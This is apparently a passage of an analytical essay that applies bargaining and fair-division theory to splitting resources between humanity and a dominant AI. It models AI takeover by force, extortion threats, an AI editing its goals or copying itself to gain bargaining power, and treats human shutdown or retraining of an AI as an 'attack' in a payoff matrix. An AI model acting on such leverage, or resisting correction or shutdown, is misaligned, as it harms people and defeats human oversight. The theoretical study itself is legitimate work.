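Thomson acknowledges that the theory does little to justify this starting point. Many economists call a division "individually rational from equal division" if everyone likes it at least as much as an equal portion. Thomson avoids the phrase because it implies that people are entitled to equal division, which "may not be a legitimate assumption". Whether humans and an AI should count as common owners is a moral question that none of the four criteria settles.

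The zero point raises a related difficulty. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) defines the "manna" as whatever the parties have to divide, and sets zero utility at the world before any of it arrived. That makes sense for an inheritance, but humans already live on Earth, so a world without the manna would leave them with nowhere to live.

The theory also works best for things that nobody has to make. According to Thomson, the main limitation of envy-freeness is that a division that is both efficient and envy-free may not exist when the parties produce goods and differ in productivity. Efficiency may require the more able party to do most of the work, and there may be no way to share the output so that neither side prefers the other's combination of work and consumption. An AI that could do nearly every job better than people would be an extreme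 case. The problem doesn't arise for land, sunlight and minerals, which already exist.

### How the Nash product leads to equal incomes

The Nash product multiplies two parties' payoffs, measured here from a threat point of zero. For divisible goods and additive utilities, the division that maximizes this product is the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which the parties buy the goods with equal amounts of money. Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace this result to work by Eisenberg and Gale.

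This holds because no transfer can increase the product of the human payoff and the AI's payoff once a division maximizes it. Moving a small part of Earth from the AI to humans raises the human payoff by a percentage that depends on 0.8 divided by the current human payoff, and lowers the AI's payoff by a percentage that depends on 0.3 divided by the AI's current payoff. Each resource must therefore go to the party with the higher ratio of the resource's value to its own total payoff.

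That higher ratio serves as the resource's price. If humans hold Earth and the AI holds space, humans' ratio for Earth is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the AI's is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For space, the AI's ratio is 0.7/0.7 = 1 and humans' is 0.25. Both prices are therefore 1. At these prices, each party spends the value of everything it holds divided by its payoff. Its payoff is that same value, so it always spends exactly 1, and the two sides have equal incomes. Neither could get more value for the same spending by buying something else, because each resource's price is at least as high as either party's ratio for it. The division is therefore a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes, which makes it envy-free.

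The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has a counterpart in fair division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare the equal-income rule with an *egalitarian* rule, which selects an efficient division in which each party values its share as much as some fraction of the whole, with the same fraction for everyone. With additive values and two parties, this gives both the same fraction of their best possible payoff, which is what Kalai and Smorodinsky recommend when the threat point is zero. In the example, the AI would get space and one eleventh of Earth, and each side's payoff would be about 0.73. So when the threat point is zero, the two best-known bargaining solutions are also recognized fair-division rules.

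The link depends on the shape of the utilities. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) explains that the two methods coincide when doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and that otherwise the Nash product may leave someone envious. For example, when a single resource is divided from a threat point of zero, the square-root utility used earlier cuts the humans' bargaining share to 33%. Equal incomes would still buy each side half, because risk-averse humans still want more of the resource. Bargaining theory and fair division can therefore lead to different shares even when nobody can seize anything, and here the difference is 17 percentage points.

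Burdens are harder to divide than goods. Humans and an AI might have to divide pollution or the risk from dangerous equipment, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that equal incomes may then fail to give a unique answer. In their example, two parties dividing three unwanted items have four competitive divisions. One gives the first party a burden of 1 and the second a burden of 2, and another reverses these amounts. The parties would still have to bargain over which of the four to use.

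### Seizure as extra income

Now suppose the AI could seize both resources at a loss of 0.1. Its threat payoff is 0.9, so it rejects the equal-income division, which gives it 0.7. Any efficient deal that the AI would accept gives it all of space and most of Earth. If humans get a fraction x of Earth, they gain 0.8x and the AI gains 0.1 − 0.3x, compared with fighting. The product of these gains is largest at x = 1/6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also x = 1/6, because humans could get at most a third of Earth, and this division gives each side half of its largest possible gain.

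| Method | Human share | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource | Half of Earth, half of space | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal incomes, or Nash from zero | All of Earth | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Egalitarian rule, or Kalai-Smorodinsky from zero | 10/11 of Earth | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Seizure as an outside option | 1/3 of Earth | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky from seizure | 1/6 of Earth | 0.13 | 0.95 |

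The last line of the table is also a market equilibrium, but with unequal incomes. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani 2010) shows that Nash's rule with any feasible threat point gives the same result as a market in which each party has 1 unit of money plus the cost, at market prices, of its threat payoff. In the example, Earth costs 6 and space costs 14. The AI gets 0.05 of value per unit of money, so its threat payoff of 0.9 costs 18 and its budget is 19. Humans have a threat payoff of zero, so their budget is 1, which buys a sixth of Earth.

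The ability to seize everything therefore works like 18 extra units of income. Under this description, the two traditions prescribe the same market rules but different budgets for the parties. A defender of either split has to justify the budgets behind it, which are 19 to 1 for the 95 to 5 split and 1 to 1 for the equal split.

A guaranteed minimum can raise the baseline above zero without force. Vazirani gives an example from mobile phone networks, where engineers shared out connection time with the zero-baseline formula. Some users occasionally got unacceptably slow connections, so the engineers let users set a minimum rate, which then served as the threat point. If an arbitrator similarly guaranteed humans a minimum of 0.3 and the AI none, Nash's rule would give humans 0.65 in the standard example. But the network operator can deliver the minimum it promises because it controls the base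 stations, and no arbitrator has that kind of control over a dominant AI.

Differences in taste reduce the effect of seizure. Humans get 0.13 here and only 0.05 in the standard example, because the AI cares less about Earth than they do. If the AI valued Earth at 0.05 and space at 0.95, it would prefer the equal-income division to a fight, and Nash's rule would give humans all of Earth even with seizure as the threat point. More generally, the AI will let humans keep Earth whenever Earth is worth less to it than what it would lose by fighting.

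The two baselines also lead to different results when the resources grow. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that under the equal-income rule for goods, nobody loses when there is more to divide. If AI technology doubled the standard resources while a fight still destroyed 0.1, an equal split would give humans 1 instead of 0.5. Nash's rule with seizure as the threat point would still give them 0.05, half of what a fight would destroy.

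### When the AI rejects every fair division

In the standard example, the AI rejects the equal split. More generally, we can prove that if both sides value everything alike and the AI's threat payoff is above one half, the AI will reject every proportional division.

Suppose the whole is worth 1 to both humans and the AI, and they value each share the same way. A proportional division gives humans a share worth at least 1/2, which leaves the AI at most 1/2. That is less than the AI's threat payoff, so it would rather fight. Envy-free divisions are also proportional, so the AI rejects them too.

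The AI doesn't have to be dominant to reject every proportional division. If a fight would destroy 10% of the resources, the AI rejects them all once its chance of winning exceeds about 56%, because its threat payoff, p(1 − c), is then above one half. If a fight would destroy 1%, a 51% chance is enough. But an AI certain to win would still accept an equal split if fighting destroyed at least half of the resources.

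The proof assumes that both sides have identical tastes. If their tastes differ, each side can get more than half by its own valuation. In the Earth-and-space example, the proportional division that is best for the AI gives humans five eighths of Earth, which is worth 0.5 to them, and leaves the AI with about 0.81. A dominant AI would reject even this division if a fight cost it 0.1, but would accept it if the cost were 0.19. Finding resources that the two sides value differently could therefore make a fair division acceptable to the AI at a much lower cost of conflict than the 0.5 required when tastes are identical.

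### How many claimants there are

Proportionality gives each of n claimants a 1/n share, so someone has to decide who counts as a claimant. If humanity is one claimant and the AI is another, each gets half of the standard resources. If about 8 billion people and the AI each count as one claimant, the AI gets roughly an eight-billionth. In the Earth-and-space example, equal incomes for every individual would give humans all of Earth and all but a tiny fraction of space. An AI that could seize 0.9 would not accept either result.

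Counting individuals can also work against humans. An AI that runs as many separate copies could argue that each copy is a claimant. With 152 billion copies and 8 billion people, humans would get 5%, the same share Nash's rule gives them when the AI threatens seizure. The AI could get this result without threats by making more copies of itself. Counting individuals therefore gives the side that can multiply fastest a reason to do so.

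*2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) describes an exact version of this equivalence, a theorem by Ehud Kalai. In the weighted form of Nash's rule, giving a party a weight of 19 has the same effect as replacing it with 19 copies of itself, each with a weight of 1. So from a threat point of zero, 19 AIs and one humanity would each get a twentieth of the standard resources, which is again a 95 to 5 split.

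Fair-division theorists allow unequal weights too. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) defines envy-freeness for parties with unequal rights by dividing the value of each share by its holder's weight before comparing them. With weights of 19 and 1, the 95 to 5 split passes this test, since 0.95/19 and 0.05/1 are both 0.05. Any split of the standard resources that gives both sides something passes for some choice of weights. Envy-freeness therefore favours an equal split only if we first assume that the two sides have equal claims.

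Treating humanity as a single claimant avoids the contest over numbers, but it hides disagreements among people. *Asymptotic Existence of Fair Divisions for Groups* (2017) notes that most of the literature assumes each party is one player or has one shared preference. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families* (2016) drops this assumption and defines three versions of envy-freeness for groups. In the unanimous version, every member must think their group's share is at least as good as any other group's. The democratic version requires this of at least half the members in each group, who might vote in a referendum. The average version compares the shares by their mean value to the group's members, on the idea that satisfied members could compensate the others.

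Suppose the human values of 0.8 for Earth and 0.2 for space are averages, with 80% of people caring only about Earth and 20% only about space. Giving Earth to humans then meets the democratic and average standards, but a fifth of humanity would consider the human share worthless. To satisfy everyone, humans would need at least half of Earth and at least half of space. The AI would envy humans if it got less than half the total value, so the only division that works is half of each. The average value to humans would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the AI's payoff from 0.7 to 0.5.

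Unanimity can also be impractical. *Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (2015) studies how many separate pieces such a division needs when the resource is something like a strip of land. For two groups with n members in total, n pieces are always enough and sometimes necessary. For one AI and all of humanity, that could mean cutting the land into about 8 billion pieces.

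## Bargaining rules designed to resist threats

An equal split ignores what the AI could do by force, while Nash's rule with freely chosen threats counts all of it, including harm that would gain the AI nothing. Some theorists have looked for a rule between these two, which would take into account what a party could get for itself but give it nothing extra for being able to hurt people.

### The coco value

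Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, consider two players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, one hot-dog vendor earns $3 per customer and another earns $1. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80, and if both vendors choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the $3 vendor had the beach alone and the other took the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total.

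To divide the $680, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, both vendors receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing, and the best they can do is $340 each. In the competitive game, each vendor receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. The $3 vendor can guarantee $100 in that game by going to the beach. Adding the two results gives $440 and $240, which the vendors can reach if the one at the beach pays the other $160 a day. This is the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive. For humans and an AI, the formula is

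AI's payoff = (greatest joint payoff)/2 + (value of the contest)/2,

where the contest is over the AI's payoff minus the humans' payoff, which the AI tries to raise and humans try to lower. Humans get the same first term minus the second.

In the standard example, the greatest joint payoff is 1, and the AI wins the contest by seizing the resources, which puts its payoff 0.9 above the humans'. The AI therefore gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and humans get 0.05, the same split as in Nash's variable-threat solution. Kalai and Kalai point out that when players can pay each other, the solutions proposed separately by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all agree with this rule.

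Now suppose the AI also has a button that lowers humans' payoff by 0.5 and doesn't affect its own. The AI's most threatening plan is to seize the resources and press the button, for payoffs of 0.9 and −0.5. The difference rises to 1.4, so the coco value gives the AI 1.2 and humans −0.2. A payoff of −0.2 means that humans hand over all the resources and still owe something, perhaps years of labour. They would accept because −0.5 is worse. In general, every unit of harm that the AI learns to inflict at no loss to itself raises its payoff by half a unit. Each side therefore has a reason to invent ways to harm the other, even though neither has to carry them out. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by a theorist who writes as Diffractor, gives an example with money. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid an action you don't care about, the coco value lets you charge them $500 for not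 doing it.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, derive the same value from different axioms and treat this feature as useful. They want to measure a position's value to its holder, including the power to make others worse off, and their main application is bribery. An official who gains nothing from a building project but can block it holds a position worth half the project's profit. If one official must approve or reject many projects together, the position is worth about a quarter of the projects' total output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are worth about 42% between them, but if either one's approval is enough, competition cuts that to about 8.5%.

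Kohlberg and Neyman also defend counting threats that a player would never carry out. In one of their games, the weaker player would get 1 and the stronger player 5 if the weaker player could not make threats. But the weaker player can choose ruin, which gives both players 0. Standard theory ignores this threat because carrying it out would be irrational. The value counts it and gives each player 3, because the stronger player would give up some of its payoff to avoid ruin. If ruin instead leaves the weaker player with −1 and the stronger player with 0, the value gives them 2.5 and 3.5.

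A threat therefore gains less if carrying it out would hurt whoever makes it. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), the single official with many projects faces an expected punishment for blocking them equal to a fraction c of the lost output, which multiplies the value of the official's position by (1 − c)². A punishment equal to half the lost output would cut that value from 25% of output to about 6%. Similarly, if pressing the button lowered the AI's own payoff by 0.3, the threat would gain it 0.1 instead of 0.25. However, nobody could fine a dominant AI the way a government can fine its officials.

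### The axiom behind the reward

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms. The players' total payoff must be as large as possible. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome must end up with more. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones must not change either player's value. Gaining a new strategy must not make a player worse off. They defend the last axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options.

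Diffractor argues for giving up this axiom because it lets a party gain from a new way to do harm. Suppose first that an accident of the AI's design forces it to seize everything and press the button. Humans, facing −0.5, would gladly pull a lever that gave the AI 1.2 and themselves −0.2. Now suppose the AI regains its other options, including the option to do no harm. By the last axiom, it must still get at least 1.2. Removing the lever makes no difference, since the two sides could reach the same result through a deal. The same argument works from the humans' side, so both get exactly the coco value.

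Diffractor objects to the second step. Humans might pay a machine that could not avoid hurting them but refuse to pay one that could stop. The game of chicken shows how a new option can make its owner worse off. A driver whose car has no steering wheel gets the right of way, because everyone can see that the car will go straight. If a mechanic fits a steering wheel, other drivers can start demanding that the driver swerve sometimes.

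Diffractor's first remedy was to change the threat point. The new one would be the outcome if talks failed and each side did what was best for itself, given what the other was doing. The two sides would then split the surplus over that outcome equally. If pressing the button left the AI even slightly worse off, the threat point would be plain seizure, and humans would get 0.05 again.

This remedy is fragile. If pressing the button doesn't affect the AI's own payoff, pressing it and leaving it alone are equally good fallbacks for the AI, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use. If the AI enjoyed pressing it even slightly, the fallback would include the full harm, and the humans' payoff would drop from 0.05 to about −0.2. One reader noted in a reply to the post that the rule also gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. An AI that could edit its own goals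 might make itself slightly cruel in order to gain 0.25.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction). Its main axiom, *threat resistance*, requires that the division stay the same if every player is given buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without harming the player who presses them, however powerful those buttons are.

The rule is simplest when one side can act and the other can only offer it resources. The acting side receives the most it could get by acting purely for its own benefit, and the other side receives the rest of the greatest joint payoff. The standard example has this form if the AI decides whether to seize the resources, a seizure always destroys 0.1, and humans can only offer the AI a share to prevent the seizure. The AI could get 0.9 by seizing, so it receives 0.9 and humans keep the remaining 0.1.

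Diffractor proved that this is the only possible answer if we accept threat resistance and four other assumptions. Neither side gets less than it could guarantee by itself. The outcome is efficient. Duplicate options make no difference. And the acting side doesn't lose by having more options, which is the disputed coco axiom, kept here for one side only. In the standard example the proof goes like this:

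1. Imagine an AI that cannot seize anything. It can press a settlement button, which gives it 0.9 and humans 0.1, or it can leave humans with everything. The AI can guarantee itself 0.9, and humans get at least 0.1 whatever it does. These guarantees add up to the whole, so the division must be 0.9 and 0.1.
2. Give the AI buttons that destroy any amount of either side's payoff. By threat resistance, the division stays the same.
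3. Let the AI seize the resources. Seizure leaves it with 0.9 and humans with 0, exactly as if it had pressed the settlement button and then destroyed 0.1 of the humans' payoff. Seizure is therefore a duplicate option and changes nothing. The same is true of seizure combined with cruelty.
4. Take away the settlement button and the destructive buttons, which leaves the original example. With fewer options the AI cannot get more than 0.9, but it can still seize the resources, so it cannot get less. By efficiency, humans get the other 0.1.

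When both sides can act, Diffractor imagines that one of them moves first and the other responds in its own interest. The first mover can pay the other side just enough to cooperate and keep whatever is left. Its *extractable surplus* is the greatest joint payoff that its action still allows, minus what the other side would get from its own best response. Each side picks the action that makes this number largest, and the formula is

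AI's payoff = (greatest joint payoff)/2 + (AI's extractable surplus − humans' extractable surplus)/2.

This has the same form as the coco value, but the second term uses a different contest. If the AI moves first and seizes the resources, the joint payoff is 0.9 and humans get nothing, so the AI can extract 0.9. If humans move first, the greatest joint payoff is 1 and the AI would take 0.9 by acting alone, so humans can extract 0.1. The AI's payoff is half the greatest joint payoff plus half the difference between these two amounts, or 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

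If the AI also presses the button that harms humans, their payoff falls from 0 to −0.5 and the joint payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The AI can still extract 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9, because the harm lowers both numbers equally and cancels out. Humans therefore get 0.1 with or without the button. Under the coco value, the button would have cut their payoff from 0.05 to −0.2.

The ROSE value therefore removes the reward for this kind of extortion, and an AI that knew humans would bargain this way would have no use for a torture device. But it still rewards seizure, because the AI gets the full 0.9 that it could take by force, as it does under the outside-option principle. The ROSE value also gives the AI a stronger reason than the coco value does to develop weapons that do less damage. Cutting the damage by 0.01 earns the AI 0.01 under the ROSE value and 0.005 under the coco value.

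### Conditional threats and other gaps

Diffractor does not claim that the rule is immune to threats. The buttons in the axiom do the same damage whatever the other side does, which is why the damage cancels. The axiom does not cover *conditional* threats, which punish some responses and spare others.

Suppose the AI can adopt a policy of hurting humans badly unless they hand over everything without a fight. If the AI moves first, the humans' best response is to surrender, which leaves the AI with 1 and humans with 0. The AI's extractable surplus rises from 0.9 to 1 and the humans' stays at 0.1, so the formula gives the AI 0.95 and humans 0.05. The threat halves the humans' share. But humans would lose the same amount whether the AI threatened a harm of 0.5 or 50, which is the improvement Diffractor emphasizes. The payoff from a conditional threat depends on what the threatener could gain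 by it, so the threatener has no reason to keep increasing the harm.

Humans would also fall to 0.05 if the damage in a takeover came only from their own resistance. An AI that moved first could then expect them to give in, since resisting would gain them nothing. The figure of 0.1 holds only if a takeover would be destructive whether or not humans resist.

Diffractor lists several other gaps. The proof covers only the case where one side can do nothing but pay, and extending it to two active sides requires assumptions that are harder to justify. Nobody has derived the rule from a model of how rational agents would behave. There is no version for players with private information, which humans and an AI would certainly have. When the parties cannot pay each other, several divisions may qualify as ROSE points, and the parties would then have to bargain again over which to use. Diffractor has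 also not proved that a ROSE point always exists in this case.

An early version for more players also failed. It treated any group of players as one large player. Diffractor tested it on a shared house containing a bomb, which counts as a player and explodes unless somebody puts a dollar in it. The rule gave the bomb too little, so it exploded. The final version averages over every order in which the players could move, and it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Any rule for many human groups and several AIs would also need to guarantee this minimum, because a party that can do better alone has no reason to join the agreement.

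### Refusing unfair offers at random

A different approach keeps the division rule but changes how people respond to bad offers. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* presents a method from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose two people can share $10 if the second accepts the first's offer, and both get nothing otherwise. The second thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. Accepting every such offer would encourage more of them, and refusing them all would lose a lot of money. Instead, the second person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so their expected gain is slightly less than $5 and they would have done better to offer half.

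If the fair share is 0.5 and the threat point is zero for both sides, humans could respond in the same way to an AI that demanded 0.95, by accepting no more than 52.6% of the time, since 0.526 × 0.95 is just under 0.5. The AI would gain nothing by asking for more than half, and humans would still get something from about half of its unfair offers. Most deals would also go through when the two sides honestly disagreed about what was fair. If the AI sincerely believed that 0.6 was fair, humans would accept slightly less than five times in six.

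An earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea, from 2013, involves no randomness. Under this rule, you accept an unfair deal only if it leaves the other side worse off than the fair deal would, even if you lose more than they do. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this version by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

All of this depends on what the AI gets when humans refuse. Let f be the AI's fair share, d its demand and t its payoff after a refusal. For the demand to bring no gain, the probability of acceptance must be at most

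(f − t)/(d − t).

If refusing to give in to a threat would be disastrous for the side making it, occasional refusal is enough to deter it. In the post's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 5 by forcing the other to swerve, and gains 2 from the fair outcome. A driver facing an opponent who has committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time, because the 3% chance of a crash reduces the opponent's expected gain to 1.85, less than the fair outcome would give.

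But a dominant AI gets 0.9 when humans refuse. With a fair share of 0.5, the numerator is negative, so no probability of acceptance works. Even if humans refused every time, the AI would get 0.9 by demanding 0.95 and only 0.5 by proposing an equal split. Random refusal can protect an equal split against an AI that is sure to win only if a fight would destroy more than half of the resources. If it destroyed 60%, humans could accept a demand for 0.95 up to 18% of the time.

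Humans could still use the method to try to keep part of the last tenth. If they considered 0.95 for the AI and 0.05 for themselves acceptable, they could remove the AI's incentive to demand 0.99 by accepting that demand no more than 55% of the time. To insist on the whole 0.1, they would have to refuse every demand above 0.9.

In the discussion of the post, one critic argues that making a threat and receiving one involve much the same decision. Humans want a fixed policy of refusal so that the AI will adapt to it, and the AI wants a fixed policy of demanding 0.99 for the same reason. The post proposes treating a committed opponent like a stone with a threat written on it, and applying the same probabilities whatever lies behind the demand. If the AI can predict that humans will follow through, it then gains nothing by committing. But humans would lose everything they were offered each time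 they refused, and they would need to know the AI's payoffs fairly well to choose the right probability.

### Arming before bargaining

So far the AI's power has been fixed when talks begin, but in the model of Anbarci and colleagues, the parties decide how much to acquire. Two parties each own some secure land and some labour, and they dispute another piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and working the land. They can then fight for the disputed land, with chances that depend on their guns, or divide it by a rule that both expect to follow. If they settle, the guns go unused and the labour that went into them is wasted.

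The model compares three rules. *Split-the-surplus* gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs. *Equal sacrifice* has both parties give up the same amount from the best payoff each could get without driving the other to fight. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses both the threat payoffs and the best payoffs, and lies between the other two.

If the two parties start with identical resources, each ends up with half of the disputed land under all three rules, and only the number of guns they make differs. They make the most under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. Under split-the-surplus, a party that makes another gun gets all of the improvement in its own claim, while both parties share the resulting loss of surplus. Under equal sacrifice, another gun directly lowers its owner's best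 payoff and helps the owner only indirectly, by lowering the opponent's best payoff.

Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects. If diplomats' complaints about sabre-rattling help to maintain a rule that gives little weight to threats, every country can spend less on weapons. This is true even though the complaints may sound hypocritical, since the diplomats' own countries are armed.

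The proof requires identical parties, though. In simulations of parties with unequal resources and technology, the ranking held when the differences were moderate, but when they were large enough, sometimes no rule was best for both parties. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both. The gap between humans and a dominant AI is very large, so the efficiency argument gives the AI no clear reason to prefer equal sacrifice.

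Humans would not gain much even if the AI adopted equal sacrifice. In the standard example, the best payoffs are 1 for the AI and 0.1 for humans. Under equal sacrifice each side gives up 0.05, which again leaves the AI with 0.95 and humans with 0.05.

Equal sacrifice does protect humans from the button, as long as they have nothing to hand over except the resources themselves. The button lowers the humans' threat payoff to −0.5, but the AI's best payoff cannot rise above 1, since it cannot receive more than everything. The three rules then give humans different amounts:

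| Rule | Human payoff without the button | With a button that costs humans 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 0.05 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Split-the-surplus would require humans to give more than they have, so the AI takes everything. If humans could also give up future labour, the AI's best payoff would rise with the harm it threatened, and equal sacrifice would give humans −0.2, the same as the coco value, because the protection comes from humans having nothing more to give.

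### When peace brings trade

In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) add trade to the arming model. Two countries each start with the same amount of a resource such as oil or water and turn some of it into guns. All of the remaining resource is contested. If they fight, the winner takes it all but has nobody to trade with. If they settle, each turns its share into a different product, and both gain by exchanging them. Fighting destroys nothing in this model, so the only losses from war are the resources used for guns and the forgone trade.

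Suppose each country starts with 1 unit, and trade makes the resource 41% more productive than it would be without exchange. Solving the model for this case gives the following results:

| How the countries settle the dispute | Share of resources spent on guns | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50% | 0.50 |
| Split-the-surplus | 41% | 0.83 |
| Nash's rule | 37% | 0.90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31% | 0.97 |

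Every rule is better than war, and the rules rank in the same order as before, with Nash's rule in the middle. The differences between rules are large. Moving from split-the-surplus to equal sacrifice raises both countries' payoffs by about 17%, even though they divide the resource equally under both.

If trade at least doubles what the resource can produce, the equal-sacrifice rule leads to no guns. A country that could choose any division would then leave its partner a good part of the resource, because otherwise the partner would have nothing to sell. Its best payoff no longer depends on either side's ability to fight, so guns cannot improve its position. The split-the-surplus rule can also lead to unarmed peace when trade multiplies output by between two and four, but the countries may get stuck in an armed peace instead. Under Nash's rule, they always make some guns.

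This would matter to a dominant AI only while it wanted things that people alone could supply. While it did, it would gain little from better weapons under the equal sacrifice rule.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos also assume that the two countries start with equal resources. They expect the ranking to hold under moderate inequality, but say the effect is unclear once one side is too poor to buy the guns it wants. Their finding that settlement is always better than war applies to a single round of bargaining. If the countries have to divide the resource again every year and cannot commit to future shares, they must keep buying guns to protect their positions. A war that eliminated the rival for good, as a complete AI takeover would, could end that expense, and the saving can be worth more than the lost trade.

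## Formal models of agreements that no outsider enforces

The bargaining rules described so far assume that the parties keep to a settlement. A dominant AI would keep to one only if it were self-enforcing. Political scientists and economists have long modelled such agreements between states, and between rulers and their subjects, and a few writers have adapted the models to AI. The results suggest which agreements could last. If several could last, ideas about fairness might help the parties choose one.

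### The bargaining model of war

Fearon and Powell developed the usual explanation of why most disputes between states end without a war, and Goldstein applies it to AI. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side then expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and a fight destroys a share c of the resources, both sides gain from any deal that gives the AI a share between p(1 − c) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). The width of that range is always c. In the standard example, the range runs from 0.9 to 1.

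In this model, some deal is always better for both sides than war, so wars need an explanation. One is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI knows it would win, but humans think they have a one-in-five chance. The AI wants at least 0.9 and humans want at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which adds up to 1.08, more than the total of 1. In the standard example, no deal is possible once humans put their chances above about 11%. If a fight would destroy only 1% of the resources, no deal is possible once they put their chances just over 1%.

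Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree often about their chances of winning a war. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. An AI could correct such mistakes by showing what it can do, but the demonstration might teach humans how to defend themselves. Each side also has a reason to bluff, so neither can simply take the other's word.

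The same arithmetic explains why Goldstein leaves out AIs far stronger than humans. The range of deals shrinks with c, until a tiny misjudgement or the ordinary difficulty of negotiating is enough to eliminate it.

### When power is shifting

War can also break out when both sides know the odds, if one of them is about to become much stronger. Goldstein describes this problem with two rounds of bargaining. For example, suppose the two sides must divide resources worth 1 this year and again next year. Whoever wins a war this year gets both years' resources, less a tenth. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now, but by next year the AI will be dominant.

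If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all of this year's resources plus the 0.1 that a dominant AI might concede next year, for a total of 1.1. Both sides would do better than by fighting if humans got 1.3 over the two years and the AI got 0.7. But the AI would have to hand over part of the humans' share next year, when it would no longer have any reason to. Humans therefore attack, and the AI, which can work this out too, has a reason to strike first.

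The longer the AI's dominance would last, the more willing humans would be to fight at poor odds. With ten later years instead of one, and no discounting, a chance of winning just over 20% would be enough to make them fight.

Gradual shifts in power are less dangerous. Goldstein cites Fearon's result that rational parties can often adjust to them through a series of small concessions. But AI may improve quickly, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and because AI systems can help build better ones. Goldstein therefore recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and better ways to measure them.

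These dangers arise mainly while an AI is becoming dominant. Once it is dominant, starting a war is not worthwhile for humans, and peace depends on whether the AI has its own reasons to maintain it.

### Repeated trade

Trade is the most obvious such reason. Salib and Goldstein start from a world without trade, in which humans and AIs can either attack each other or leave each other alone. Humans might attack by shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

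| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and humans are in the same position, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked.

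In the model, giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted can solve this, but only for some payoffs. The right works like a transfer from humans to AIs when humans exploit them. A transfer of 1,500 would give an obedient AI 1,500 and leave humans with 3,500, and neither side would want to change course. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would have to keep more than 3,000. Otherwise, humans would rather leave the AI alone, which would give it a chance to attack.

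Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. No court could enforce a promise not to attack, but a court could enforce the sale of a vaccine for computing time. Suppose each sale is worth 3 to each side, while an attack is worth up to 5,000 to the attacker but ends all future trade. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001 from trading, which is more than it could have taken by force.

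That calculation counts distant sales as fully as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would, in general, just mean that more sales were required, but this is true only for a very patient trader. If each sale is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, a trader would have to value next year's sales at at least about 80% of this year's. A less patient trader would attack no matter how many sales lay ahead. The figures are only illustrative, and billions of contracts could run at once, so the gains from trade might be much larger. The result depends on how large those gains are in each period compared with the prize for attacking.

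Peace isn't guaranteed even if trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate.

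A dominant AI would not need this reassurance, because it has no reason to fear a human attack. It only has to compare what it could seize with what it could gain from trade.

### What happens as the AI grows stronger

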